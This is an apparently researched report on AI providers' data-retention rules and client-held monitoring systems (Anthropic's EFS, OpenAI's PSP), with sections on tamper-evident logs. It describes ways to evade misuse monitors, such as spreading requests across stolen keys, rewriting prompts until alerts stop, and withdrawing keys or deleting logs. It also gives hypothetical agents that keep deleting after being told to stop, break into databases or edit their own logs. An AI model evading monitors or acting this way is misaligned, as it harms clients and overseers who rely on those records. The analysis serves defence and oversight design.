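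Clients with ZDR may also deserve less suspicion than the public. If the odds for their accounts are 1 to 100,000, an attacker has to send about 13 additional suspicious requests before the provider reaches the same probability. But AWS stores no prompts for older Claude models, whichever client sends them, so ZDR clients are a less select group than they may seem. Attackers would also have a reason to choose any route where nobody monitors requests over time.

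### Whether the provider has to hold the text

Someone therefore has to keep a record of past requests, but it may need to contain much less than the full text. If requests were independent, a provider could keep one running total for each account, update it after each request and delete the text immediately. Anthropic was already keeping classifier results for ZDR clients, so it had the data for such a total without the new rule.

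The argument for keeping text is that a provider can't tell from a running total of scores whether ten requests were near-copies or two questions belonged to one plan. A score also reflects only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. If Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak on day 20, it can search stored prompts for earlier uses, but old scores won't reveal them. Nor can a reviewer tell from a score alone whether an alarm was false. Topic labels, or numerical fingerprints that let software compare prompts without storing the words, would solve some of these problems, but they would also preserve more of the information that the client wanted deleted.

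A shorter storage period might be enough to detect some attacks. With the invented numbers above, and counting only suspicious requests, a 30-day log would have at least even odds of exposing an attacker who sends 1.7 or more such requests a day. For a seven-day log, the attacker would have to send about 7.3 a day. An automated attacker could send every variation in a best-of-N attack in an afternoon, so even one day's storage might reveal it. A patient spy who sends one suspicious request a day would probably escape detection even with a 30-day log.

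Anthropic has not explained in any of its announcements why it chose 30 days, and no public argument for that exact figure seems to exist. In September, it wrote only that detection requires storage "for a meaningful period of time". Its white paper on the policy, as Forrester describes it, covers the uses of the data, the safeguards and the cases in which Anthropic keeps data longer. Forrester suggests that the figure matches a White House order under which AI companies can voluntarily share models with the government before release. That is weak evidence, because the order, as Forrester describes it, concerns models, not clients' prompts. Anthropic may simply have chosen 30 days because it was already a common default, which OpenAI uses for its abuse-monitoring logs.

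Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that another company can hold the text. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that, at the launch, AWS warned Bedrock clients that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". By the time Fable 5.1 came out in September, AWS had taken over the storage and review. Anthropic still allows AWS to offer the model, so it evidently accepts this division of work.

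Dividing the traffic makes attacks harder to detect, though, because AWS can compare only the requests it handles. If an attacker sent 20 suspicious requests through each of three cloud hosts, each host would calculate a probability of about 0.4%, while a provider that held all 60 requests could reach 85% if it linked the accounts. This is the best argument for provider custody, but it requires Anthropic to hold the text from every platform, which Anthropic no longer insists on. Hosts could make some of the same comparisons by exchanging fingerprints or alerts about suspicious accounts.

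### What clients objected to

JetStream Security, which published advice on the rule, listed privileged legal communications among the material that Anthropic would store. Privilege protects confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients, and letting an outsider read them can put that protection at risk. A firm that defends accused hackers has less reason to be reassured by Anthropic's promise that people read only some conversations, because the firm's prompts would probably trigger the classifiers more often than most.

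Many businesses also handle their own customers' data and have promised those customers that only named companies will process it. According to InfoQ, adding Anthropic meant amending data-processing agreements, updating lists of subcontractors and reviewing the legal basis for each use. HIPAA also requires hospitals to have a special contract with any outside company that handles patient data for them. One person quoted by InfoQ had such a contract with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would offer one for use through Bedrock. Anthropic now tells healthcare clients which configurations its own contracts cover.

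The two companies also gave different answers about where the data would be. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, noticed that AWS said the data would leave its boundary, while Anthropic said in a help article that data retained through Bedrock would stay in AWS. He suggested both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the text where AWS stored it, but neither company had confirmed this in writing.

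Farris also worried that American authorities could demand European clients' data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, a US law that covers data American companies hold abroad. Under zero data retention (ZDR), there had been no stored text to demand. Moving the text back to AWS doesn't remove this risk, because AWS also belongs to an American company. A German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the rule a "deal breaker".

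Farris also criticised the launch itself. Anyone whose key had the right permission could accept retention for a whole AWS account with a single command, so the thief who stole the bank's key might have accepted it on the bank's behalf in order to use Fable. AWS records one form of this command under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so the bank's alarms could miss it. A client can block the change across its organisation, but Farris found that AWS hadn't published instructions for doing so when the models launched.

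Objections came from outside regulated industries too. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a September article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the puzzles. The article also says that many businesses declined to use the model, but doesn't say how many.

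The best-known case is Microsoft's. Citing unnamed sources, Warren (2026) reported in The Verge article *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Reuters also carried the story, but it was citing The Verge, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, so the coverage counts as one report. If the report is accurate, Microsoft's lawyers were hesitating over a model that the company was selling to its own clients through Foundry.

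Some clients defended the rule. In its first help article, Anthropic quoted the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company, in support of its approach. Anthropic chose those quotations, so they are weak evidence of what clients in general think. In September, Stripe also endorsed Anthropic's plan to let clients keep the logs in their own cloud accounts.

In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the decision would be "unpopular" with customers used to zero retention, and said the rule could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". By then the reported restriction at Microsoft was two months old, but Anthropic may have drafted the passage earlier, since it uses the future tense. OpenAI didn't follow, and it reaffirmed its own offer of zero retention a week after the risk report.

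Anthropic also called the rule "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests. A company that knowingly takes a commercial risk probably believes its own argument, but that doesn't show that stored text catches attacks that classifiers miss. Anthropic could support the claim by publishing how many such attacks it has found since June, but its announcements give no figure.

### The interim exemption

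Within weeks of the risk report, Anthropic began to make exceptions to its 30-day retention rule. From September 2026, eligible clients could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until Anthropic's monitoring of client-held logs was ready. Anthropic later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. The exemption was temporary and the 30-day rule remained the default, so "drops" overstates the change in the headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The article presented the exemption as a retreat after pressure from businesses.

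Anthropic or the cloud host contacts the organisations it considers eligible, and others can apply through a form. The offer covers only a client's internal business applications. The bank could use Fable under ZDR to help its analysts, but apparently not in a chatbot for its customers. A company that sells a product built on Claude can pass the exemption on to its eligible business clients only if it has agreed terms with Anthropic.

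The restriction to internal use is a reasonable way to reduce misuse, because a bank knows who its analysts are and can discipline them, but it doesn't protect against a stolen key. Classifiers still check each request, but for exempt clients Anthropic gave up comparing stored requests, which it had called essential in August. Presumably it judged the risk from selected clients small enough to accept for a few months. If an attacker uses an exempt client's account in that period, Anthropic may have little evidence to show that its judgment was wrong.

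On Bedrock, the exemption ends on December 31, 2026. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported that Anthropic planned to release an early version of the new monitoring on November 23, leaving Bedrock clients less than six weeks to move.

For a Bedrock client that hasn't moved by January 1, the outcome should depend on its account's retention setting, which it may have chosen months earlier. If the account is set to zero retention, AWS blocks calls to any model that requires storage, so the client would get error messages. If the client had already accepted storage and review, AWS would start keeping its prompts and the client would notice nothing.

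## Monitoring logs that the client holds

After December 31, a Bedrock client that wants both Fable and zero data retention will need Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in which Anthropic's software searches a log that the client stores. OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing (PSP). Both systems address the objection to an outside company holding the text, but the client must keep the log available to the software. Under Anthropic's system, the client must also investigate what the software finds.

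### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed PSP on August 19 and began rolling it out in September, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Suppose the bank uses PSP and the thief with its stolen key sends a request:

1. Classifiers check the request on its own, as they already do for every ZDR client.
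2. The prompt and response go into storage that the bank controls. OpenAI makes this storage a condition of combining PSP with ZDR.
3. OpenAI's software reads related requests together and looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around a safeguard.
4. If it finds one, the bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the bank's access. The bank can investigate in its own records and appeal.

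OpenAI also wants PSP to catch agents that exceed their authority, for example by continuing to act after someone tells them to stop. In the backup case, the log might show that the engineer typed "stop" and that the model then requested another deletion.

The preview left out how often the software reads the log, how far back it reads and which requests count as related. OpenAI's current terms refer clients to a set-up guide and a technical white paper. A client would want to find these details there before relying on the system.

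The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI also gave few details about false alarms. The only remedy OpenAI described is an appeal, which would work poorly for a law firm if privileged documents had triggered the alert.

### Encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers

In August, OpenAI said it was also developing an option in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that the client controls. The closest provision in its current terms is Private Retention with PSP, formerly called "Eyes Off". OpenAI can impose this on a ZDR client for particular models after giving written notice.

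The terms describe Private Retention logs as encrypted but don't specify who holds the keys, and they allow people to review the content if the law requires it. If the client alone could unlock the log, OpenAI would need the client's help for such a review. A client that wants sole control of the keys should therefore ask for it explicitly.

The provider's software can read the log even when the client controls the encryption key. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes how this works in the company's general key-management service, which is separate from PSP. The client keeps a master key in its own cloud account. OpenAI encrypts the text with separate data keys and stores each data key next to the text, locked so that only the master key can open it. To read the text, OpenAI sends the locked data key to the client's key service, which unlocks it and sends it back. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK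 with AWS KMS* describes a similar service, in which the client creates the key and then gives Anthropic access to it.

So the client can refuse to unlock the text. If its key service logs each request, the client can also see when the provider's software made one. But the software can read the text for as long as the client approves its requests, and it needs to read the text to monitor anything.

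Private Retention also stores less than PSP does in its standard form. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of the other requests, but it doesn't give the size of the sample. If it were 5%, and an attacker split a plan into two questions that each looked harmless, the chance that OpenAI kept both would be:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Sampling could still expose an attacker who sends thousands of similar requests, but it is a poor way to catch a plan split into a few innocent-looking ones.

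### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced EFS on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23. The client first provides storage in its own cloud account, on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, and sets the keys and access rules.

The model then answers requests as usual, with the real-time classifiers still running. After each answer, the text moves into the client's storage, and Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud host keeps a copy afterward. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which describes the beta's documentation, adds that the records can include the model's reasoning, the working text it produces before an answer. This could help an investigator understand why an agent deleted the backups, though reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what led to an action.

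Anthropic's software searches the stored records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, such as by breaking into an internal database to finish a task. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg's Metz that the software would carry out "occasional 15-minute scans". That might mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. The timing of the scans matters to the bank because a thief's automated attack could finish before an occasional scan begins.

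It is also unclear how far back the software looks. The client must keep the text for 30 days, but Help Net Security pointed out in September that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the length of the "rolling window" the software analyses. If the window were seven days, the software wouldn't analyse the other 23 days of text, though the client's own investigators could still use it.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or responses. The client's security team collects the alert from storage or through an API and can feed it into the software it already uses for other security alerts. The team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

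It isn't obvious how the team can do that. Exame reports that EFS stores its records in a protected format that the client's own staff can't read directly. Anthropic may provide a tool that opens flagged transcripts, or it may expect clients to look up the identifier in their own logs. Until a client knows which, keeping its own content log and testing whether the identifiers match would be safer. The bank might then store every conversation twice, once for Anthropic's software and once for its own staff.

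The unreadable format could also complicate deletion requests. If someone asks the bank to erase her data, the bank can't search the EFS records for her name. If it has set the records to expire after 30 days, it could let them expire, which would happen at roughly the time its reply is due.

On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests sent from a workspace set up for EFS through the Messages API, the standard interface for prompts and answers. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic runs for clients. The gap in agent sessions matters because long-running agents are one of the main reasons for monitoring across requests.

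In September, Anthropic described client-owned storage, client-managed keys and fully automated review as three options that a client turns on separately. Client-owned storage alone may not rule out review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the client pays its cloud host to store, read and move the data. Turow expects these costs to be "immaterial".

### What Anthropic itself receives

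Anthropic stressed in its September announcement that alerts go directly to the client and that its employees don't have to review anything. That could mean Anthropic learns nothing about an alert, or only that its staff don't read the conversations that triggered it.

The November reports support the second reading. Turow said that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data, and Abdullahi writes that Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata". Both accounts are consistent with the September announcement, which didn't list what Anthropic would receive. But the best evidence is still an executive's remark to a reporter, which doesn't bind Anthropic as a contract would.

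The remark also doesn't specify which fields an alert would include. If an alert had only a date and a category, Anthropic would learn that something had happened at the bank. If it also had the access key's identifier and the network address, Anthropic could check whether the same address had appeared at other clients, but it would also learn more about the bank's employees.

The reports about Bedrock are harder to reconcile. Help Net Security reports that the host operates the safeguards and that the entire data flow stays within the host's environment. But Turow said that Anthropic would get an alert, and he was describing software that the cloud host runs. Either the alert doesn't count as part of the data flow, or Anthropic receives alerts only from some platforms.

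Anthropic says that on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the host is the data processor, the company that handles personal data on the client's behalf. If an alert that identifies an employee goes to Anthropic, a regulated client may have to add Anthropic to its list of recipients, which is some of the paperwork EFS was supposed to spare it. To check this, the client could ask for a sample alert showing every field that Anthropic receives, and attach it to the contract.

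### The designs side by side

| | PSP with ZDR | Private Retention with PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Client's storage | OpenAI's storage | Client's cloud account |
| What the log contains | Prompts and responses | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Prompts, responses and possibly the model's reasoning |
| Who controls the keys | Client, presumably | Not stated in the terms | Client |
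| Who runs the software | OpenAI | OpenAI | The cloud host on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments; otherwise Anthropic, by implication |
| How often it reads the log | Not stated in the preview | Not stated in the terms | "Occasional 15-minute scans" |
| What the client receives | Full alert | Not stated in the terms | Safety Case, without the text |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity | Presumably the same | An alert without the text, according to Turow |
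| Whether the provider's staff can read the text | Only if the client shares it | Only if the law requires it | No, according to Anthropic |
| Who may suspend the account | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated in the announcement |

OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies in both of its columns.

The companies differ most in the last row. OpenAI says it uses alerts to decide on enforcement. Turow said that the client decides how to respond to an EFS alert. Anthropic's usage policies still apply, however, so presumably Anthropic can close an account on its own platform and AWS can do so on Bedrock. A client that chose EFS to handle alerts alone would need a contract that says when the provider may intervene.

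### Hiding content during processing

Encryption protects a log in storage. But an ordinary model server must hold readable text in memory to answer a prompt, and software must do the same to analyse a log. OpenAI and Anthropic promise that their staff don't look at this text. An administrator who broke the promise, or an intruder with the same access, might be able to copy the text from the machine.

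OpenAI is testing a system called Private Inference that would close this gap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the closed trial on November 25. The system uses confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to all other software on the machine, including administrators' software. Apple takes a similar approach to Siri requests it processes in the cloud.

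The client can't see inside the data centre, so it needs evidence that the protected program is the one it was promised. Attestation provides this evidence, usually in the following way:

1. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of its code and signs it with a key built into the chip.
2. The client's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
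3. If they match, it sends the prompt in a form that only the protected program can decrypt.

OpenAI's version may differ. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported that the company had not disclosed the technical design, the participating clients, the launch date or the price. The head of the project said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity to expand the trial.

A provider that can't see content even during processing can still monitor a good deal. It has the metadata, so it could notice that the bank's key is in use from a new network address at three in the morning. It can also run classifiers inside the protected environment that read each prompt and send out only a category and severity. To compare requests over time, software in the same environment could fetch earlier ones from the client's storage. The client's key service would unlock them only for a program with the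 right fingerprint. OpenAI sells PSP and Private Inference together in a package called Private Intelligence, which suggests that it plans something like this.

Unless a client shared its conversations, the provider's staff couldn't read them to find out whether an alarm was false, or collect examples of a new jailbreak to train a better classifier. Updates would also be slower, because every change to a classifier changes the program's fingerprint, and someone has to check the new version before the client's software accepts it. If OpenAI found a dangerous jailbreak, it would have to choose between waiting for those checks and refusing to serve clients that hadn't finished them.

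Attestation also shows only which program is running, and a program with a known fingerprint can still leak secrets, even through very short alerts. An alert with one of 20 categories and one of four severity levels has 80 possible values, or less than seven bits of information. That is far too little to carry a document, but if one category were "unannounced merger", a single alert from an investment bank could be worth a lot of money. The client, or an inspector it trusts, would have to check the fingerprint and also read the list of categories and the code that assigns them.

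### Staffing the alert queue

Suppose a large client runs a million sessions a month, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitoring software detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate would be respectable for software that has to infer people's intentions.

True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The client's staff would receive about 1,009 alerts a month, of which only 1 in 112 would be true. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing them would take 252 hours a month, the work of more than one and a half full-time staff. If each alert took an hour, because the reviewer had to find the engineer and ask what she was doing, the client would need six or seven people.

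Better detection hardly changes the workload, but fewer false alarms change it a lot:

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Software detects every harmful session | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| A second check passes 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 8 | 50 | 14% |

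The second check could be another program or a junior analyst. With it, the client misses about one more attack a month, and it works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks are programs that flag anything mentioning malware, the second will confirm most of the first one's false alarms.

Grouping sessions by user could also shorten the queue. If 40 security engineers cause most of the false alarms through their ordinary work, combining each engineer's sessions would produce a few dozen cases instead of a thousand alerts. EFS looks for patterns across requests and can list several transcripts in one case, so its queue may be shorter than this example suggests.

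A small client faces a different problem. With 10,000 sessions a month and the same rates, it gets about 10 false alerts a month and one true alert every 11 months. That is few enough to read, but after more than 100 false alerts in a row, few people would check the next one carefully.

The client also needs someone on duty when urgent alerts arrive. If an alert about a stolen key arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the thief could use the key all weekend. It would help to send alerts about credentials straight to someone who can cancel a key at night, and leave the rest for office hours.

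Neither company gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate in its announcement, and no independent party seems to have published measurements of either system. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* said clients would have to judge the system's detection and false alarms once it ran at a larger scale. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried EFS before the public beta and may already have some figures.

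A client could roughly measure the detection rate itself by having its security team act out 50 attacks and counting how many produce an alert. If 45 do, the best estimate is 90%, but the true rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The team should agree on the test with the provider first, because the provider might otherwise cut off the client's access to the model.

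### A client that misuses the model

Both systems send alerts to the client, which is a mistake if the client is the attacker. A criminal company with an EFS account would learn from each Safety Case which of its transcripts looked suspicious. It could rewrite its prompts until the alerts stopped, and report to Anthropic that every case had been a false alarm.

OpenAI has the clearer answer to the problem of a client that is itself a criminal company. It receives the category and severity of each alert whatever the client does, and can act on them without the client's agreement. It can also move the client to Safety Retention and read what OpenAI's classifiers flag, but only after written notice. The full alerts would still help the client improve its prompts, so OpenAI would have to act quickly.

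Anthropic relies partly on restricting EFS to eligible organisations and on the classifiers that check each request. If it receives its own alert, it could notice a client that calls all 40 of its malware cases false. It couldn't tell from the alerts alone whether the client was a criminal or a security company, and would have to ask for the text or decide without it.

Often the client is honest and the misuser is one of its employees. Client-held logs work well in that situation, because the employer knows the employee's job and can question her. The main precaution is to make sure she isn't the person who reads the alerts.

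### Withdrawn keys and deleted logs

If the client withdraws its key, the encrypted log stays in place, but the provider's software can no longer read it. Classifiers still check new requests one at a time, as under ordinary ZDR. The companies' announcements don't cover what happens next. OpenAI requires client-controlled storage for PSP with ZDR, and Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for Fable, so a client that makes the log unusable presumably loses its right to the arrangement at some point.

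It is hard to decide when that point should come. An immediate cut-off would punish innocent clients, because key services sometimes fail and administrators sometimes change the wrong permission. A week's grace would let an attacker who controls the account withdraw the key, attack for six days and restore it. One possible compromise is to treat the first failed read as an alert and suspend only the most capable models if the client hasn't restored access within a few hours.

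An honest client might also withdraw the key when the log is most needed. When the bank discovers the theft, its staff may hurry to disable every credential they can find, including the encryption key that unlocks the log. They can restore the key if they only disabled it, but if they destroyed it, they have lost the text of the thief's prompts unless the bank kept another copy.

Deletion of the log itself is worse, because under EFS neither the provider nor the host keeps a copy. It could happen by accident, since many companies have rules that automatically empty cloud storage after a week, and a new storage area for EFS might inherit one. The software would keep scanning whatever was left, and unless it also checked the age of the oldest record, it would report nothing wrong. Checking for missing records requires separate evidence of what the log should contain.

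### Alerts that nobody reads

Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for a client to respond to an alert. The large banks that helped design EFS have security teams that work around the clock, but a 30-person software company may have nobody watching its alerts after the one engineer who set them up leaves.

Under PSP, an ignored alert may still lead to action, because OpenAI has its own copy of the category and severity and can restrict the account. The software company might then notice a problem only when its product stops working. Under EFS, the outcome depends on whether Anthropic follows up. If Anthropic can see the status of each Safety Case, it could send a reminder when a serious case has been open for two days, and suspend access if nobody answers.

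Such deadlines could cut an investigation short. A bank may want to watch a thief for a while to find out how he got in, and it could not do so if the provider suspended the account after 48 hours. A contract could let the client acknowledge an alert and ask for more time, so that the deadline applies only if the client does not respond.

### Attacks spread across several clients

An attacker who has stolen keys from several companies can split the work across those keys. Software that reads one client's log at a time can link only that client's accounts to each other.

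With the invented figures from the previous section, an account became more likely than not to belong to an attacker at its 51st suspicious request. Suppose the software raises an alert at that point, and an attacker has keys from 50 companies. The attacker could send 50 suspicious requests through each company's account, 2,500 in total, without triggering an alert. If the companies' logs were in one place and the software linked the requests, it could raise an alert at the 51st.

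Anthropic could compare requests from different clients when it stored them on its own platform for 30 days, but it may have given up this ability by moving logs to clients. Under EFS, it might be able to compare alerts from different clients if it receives enough metadata, but weak evidence that never triggers an alert stays in each client's storage. OpenAI names coordination across accounts as a risk that PSP is meant to address, but it doesn't say in the preview whether its software compares the logs of different clients.

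The software could send the provider slightly more than alerts, such as a running score for each network address, even when the score is low. But a careful attacker would use a different address for each key, and sending more details to counter this would also reveal more about honest clients to the provider.

Confidential computing is more promising. Several clients could set their key services to unlock their logs for the same attested program, which would compare the text inside protected memory and send out only alerts. Neither company has announced such a system. Rival banks would also be hard to persuade, because each would have to accept that one program reads both banks' prompts.

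## Protecting logs against alteration and omission

Anthropic's and OpenAI's new monitoring systems can search a log that the client stores, but the client may have reason to change that log. If an employee of the bank had misused the model, a manager could delete her prompts before an investigator arrived. A provider that held the log would have a similar reason to change it if its model had ignored an order to stop. An intruder with administrator rights can erase the traces of a break-in, and an agent that runs commands may be able to edit the file that records them. A client can make such changes harder and arrange for them to leave evidence.

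### Permissions and write-once storage

The simplest protection is to separate permission to write to the log from permission to read it. An agent's software needs to add entries but not to read or delete old ones, while investigators only need to read them. The log should also be on a different machine from the agent, because whoever controls a machine can usually override its permissions. In the design of *aiAuthZ* (2026), a separate service authorises the agent's actions and writes the log, and the agent's own software holds no keys.

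Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record before a set date. It protects the log even from someone who has stolen an administrator's password, as long as no administrator can make that date earlier. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider write-once storage with a hash chain sufficient for a company's internal audits. This combination is less convincing to an outsider who suspects the company itself, because the company could copy an edited log into a new store and present that copy.

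### A hash chain of four entries

A hash function turns any text into a short number, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can find two texts that share one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte fingerprints. A hash chain calculates each log entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint.

Suppose an agent's log records how many files each of four commands deleted. As a toy hash function, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number of files, and keep the last three digits:

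| Entry | Files deleted | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 012 |
| 2 | 4,312 | 7 × 12 + 4,312 = 4,396 | 396 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 × 396 + 3 = 2,775 | 775 |
| 4 | 25 | 7 × 775 + 25 = 5,450 | 450 |

Suppose someone changes the second entry from 4,312 files to 40. An investigator who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 124, but the log contains 396. If the forger replaces 396 with 124, the third entry's fingerprint should be 871 instead of 775. The forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the last one becomes 122. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who noted the original last fingerprint, 450, can tell that it has changed.

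The toy function is too weak for real use because changing 4,312 to 312 would leave every fingerprint unchanged. SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

Even with a good fingerprint function, the chain can't expose a change to the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log, and the chain alone exposed the changes at every position except the last. A forger can also cut off the end of a chain and leave a shorter one that looks intact. The operator therefore has to regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place the forger can't reach.

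An operator may need to erase logged content at a customer's request without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* calculates the chain from fingerprints of the content, so the operator can erase the content, keep the fingerprints, and still verify the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content and can erase it by destroying the key, but they warn that deleting one entry's key is useless if the operator can derive it again from a master key. They don't claim that this method satisfies the GDPR.

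### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

An investigator needs a record of every later entry to check one entry against the end of a chain. A Merkle tree shortens this check. The software fingerprints each entry, then each pair of fingerprints, then each pair of those results, until one fingerprint, the root, remains. In a log of four entries, an investigator can check the second against the root with only the fingerprint of the first and the combined fingerprint of the third and fourth. For a million entries, 20 fingerprints (640 bytes) are enough. A client can therefore prove that one prompt belongs to the log without disclosing any other prompt.

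The operator periodically signs a checkpoint, which states the root and the number of entries. Another short proof can show that a later checkpoint covers every entry that an earlier one did, unchanged. Website security already relies on this method. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers. Most designs for agent logs borrow from it.

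An operator can keep two signed logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the insurer. Each log would pass every check if examined separately. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, chains and trees exposed none of these duplicate histories. Only a root recorded outside the operator's control exposed them.

Such a record can come from a witness, an outside party that signs a checkpoint only after verifying that the new log extends the last version it signed. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint of each log. In the protocol's example, a proof of four fingerprints shows that a later version with 149 more entries extends a log of 20,852,014 entries.

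According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness can show that an operator only added entries, but several are needed to catch an operator who shows different histories to different people. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and an investigator requires 8 signatures. Any two groups of 8 share at least one witness, who would refuse to sign the second history if honest. If the investigator requires 10 signatures, any two groups share at least 5 witnesses, and the operator would have to corrupt all of the shared ones.

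The network that transparency.dev describes has 15 devices with custodians in different places, but a single team is behind it, so the devices are not 15 fully independent witnesses. The logs it lists concern software, such as Android releases. A bank would probably have to find its own witnesses, perhaps its auditor and an industry body.

Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish roots on a public blockchain, which they consider worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral witness. A bank and its provider can name a witness in their contract.

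Neither method protects entries that an intruder changes before the next checkpoint. If the log records one entry a second and has a checkpoint every 100 entries, the intruder has up to 100 seconds to change an entry. An intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log can also add false entries, which will pass every later check.

### Fingerprints held by a second party

The client could keep the text of each exchange while the provider or a third party keeps only a fingerprint of it. No provider seems to offer this yet. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, built a prototype of the main component, a signature that the provider attaches to each answer and that covers fingerprints of the request and the answer. For a bank with zero data retention (ZDR), a complete arrangement might work like this:

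1. The bank sends a prompt along with a long random number.
2. The provider's software calculates a fingerprint from the prompt, the answer and the random number, signs it, and returns it with the answer.
3. The provider deletes the text and the random number. It keeps the fingerprint, the time and the request identifier.
4. The bank stores the text, the random number and the signed fingerprint.
5. If there is a dispute a year later, the bank shows the exchange to an investigator, who recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the provider's copy.

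If the two fingerprints match, the bank has disclosed exactly the text that passed through the provider's service. This check keeps the bank from rewriting an embarrassing prompt and the provider from denying what its model answered. A million fingerprints take only 32 MB, so the provider could keep them for years.

A match doesn't establish who typed the prompt, and a thief with the bank's key would also get valid fingerprints. Guan points out that a match also doesn't prove that an answer is true, show which version of the model's weights produced it, or rule out hidden instructions added by the provider. If the provider signs a false fingerprint, the signature proves only that the provider signed it. The client also can't recover lost text from its fingerprint.

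The provider would learn the number and timing of the bank's requests, which its metadata already contains. The random number keeps the fingerprints from also revealing what the requests contain. If the bank's agent sent the same form each time with only the customer number changed, anyone who had fingerprints made without a random number could calculate one for every possible customer until one matched. Including the random number makes this guessing infeasible, provided that the provider deletes the random number. A client with ZDR would still want its contract to state whether the provider may keep fingerprints.

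Changing even one character of the text changes the fingerprint, which could make an honest client look dishonest. Software between the bank and the provider may reorder the fields of a request or add a routing label, so Guan converts requests to a standard form before fingerprinting them and lets the client choose which fields the fingerprint covers. Long answers arrive in pieces, and a dropped connection leaves the client with only some of them. The prototype can sign the pieces as they arrive, so an investigator can verify that a partial answer is the beginning of the full one.

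The client could also send out much less. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, proposes that an organisation keep its log private and give witnesses only signed checkpoints on a declared schedule. A missing checkpoint then raises suspicion by itself. The two designs differ in what an outsider can detect:

| | Fingerprint of each exchange, held by the provider | Checkpoints of the client's log, held by a witness |
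|---|---|---|
| Client edits an old entry | Detected | Detected, if a checkpoint already covers the entry |
| Client removes an old entry | Detected | Detected, if a checkpoint already covers the entry |
| Client never logs a request | Detected | Not detected |
| What the other party learns | Number and time of requests | Size of the log and timing of checkpoints |

### Integrity and completeness

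A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them. It can pass every test of integrity and still be incomplete, because the software may have left something out.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. An investigator with only the agent's log would not have found this discrepancy. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

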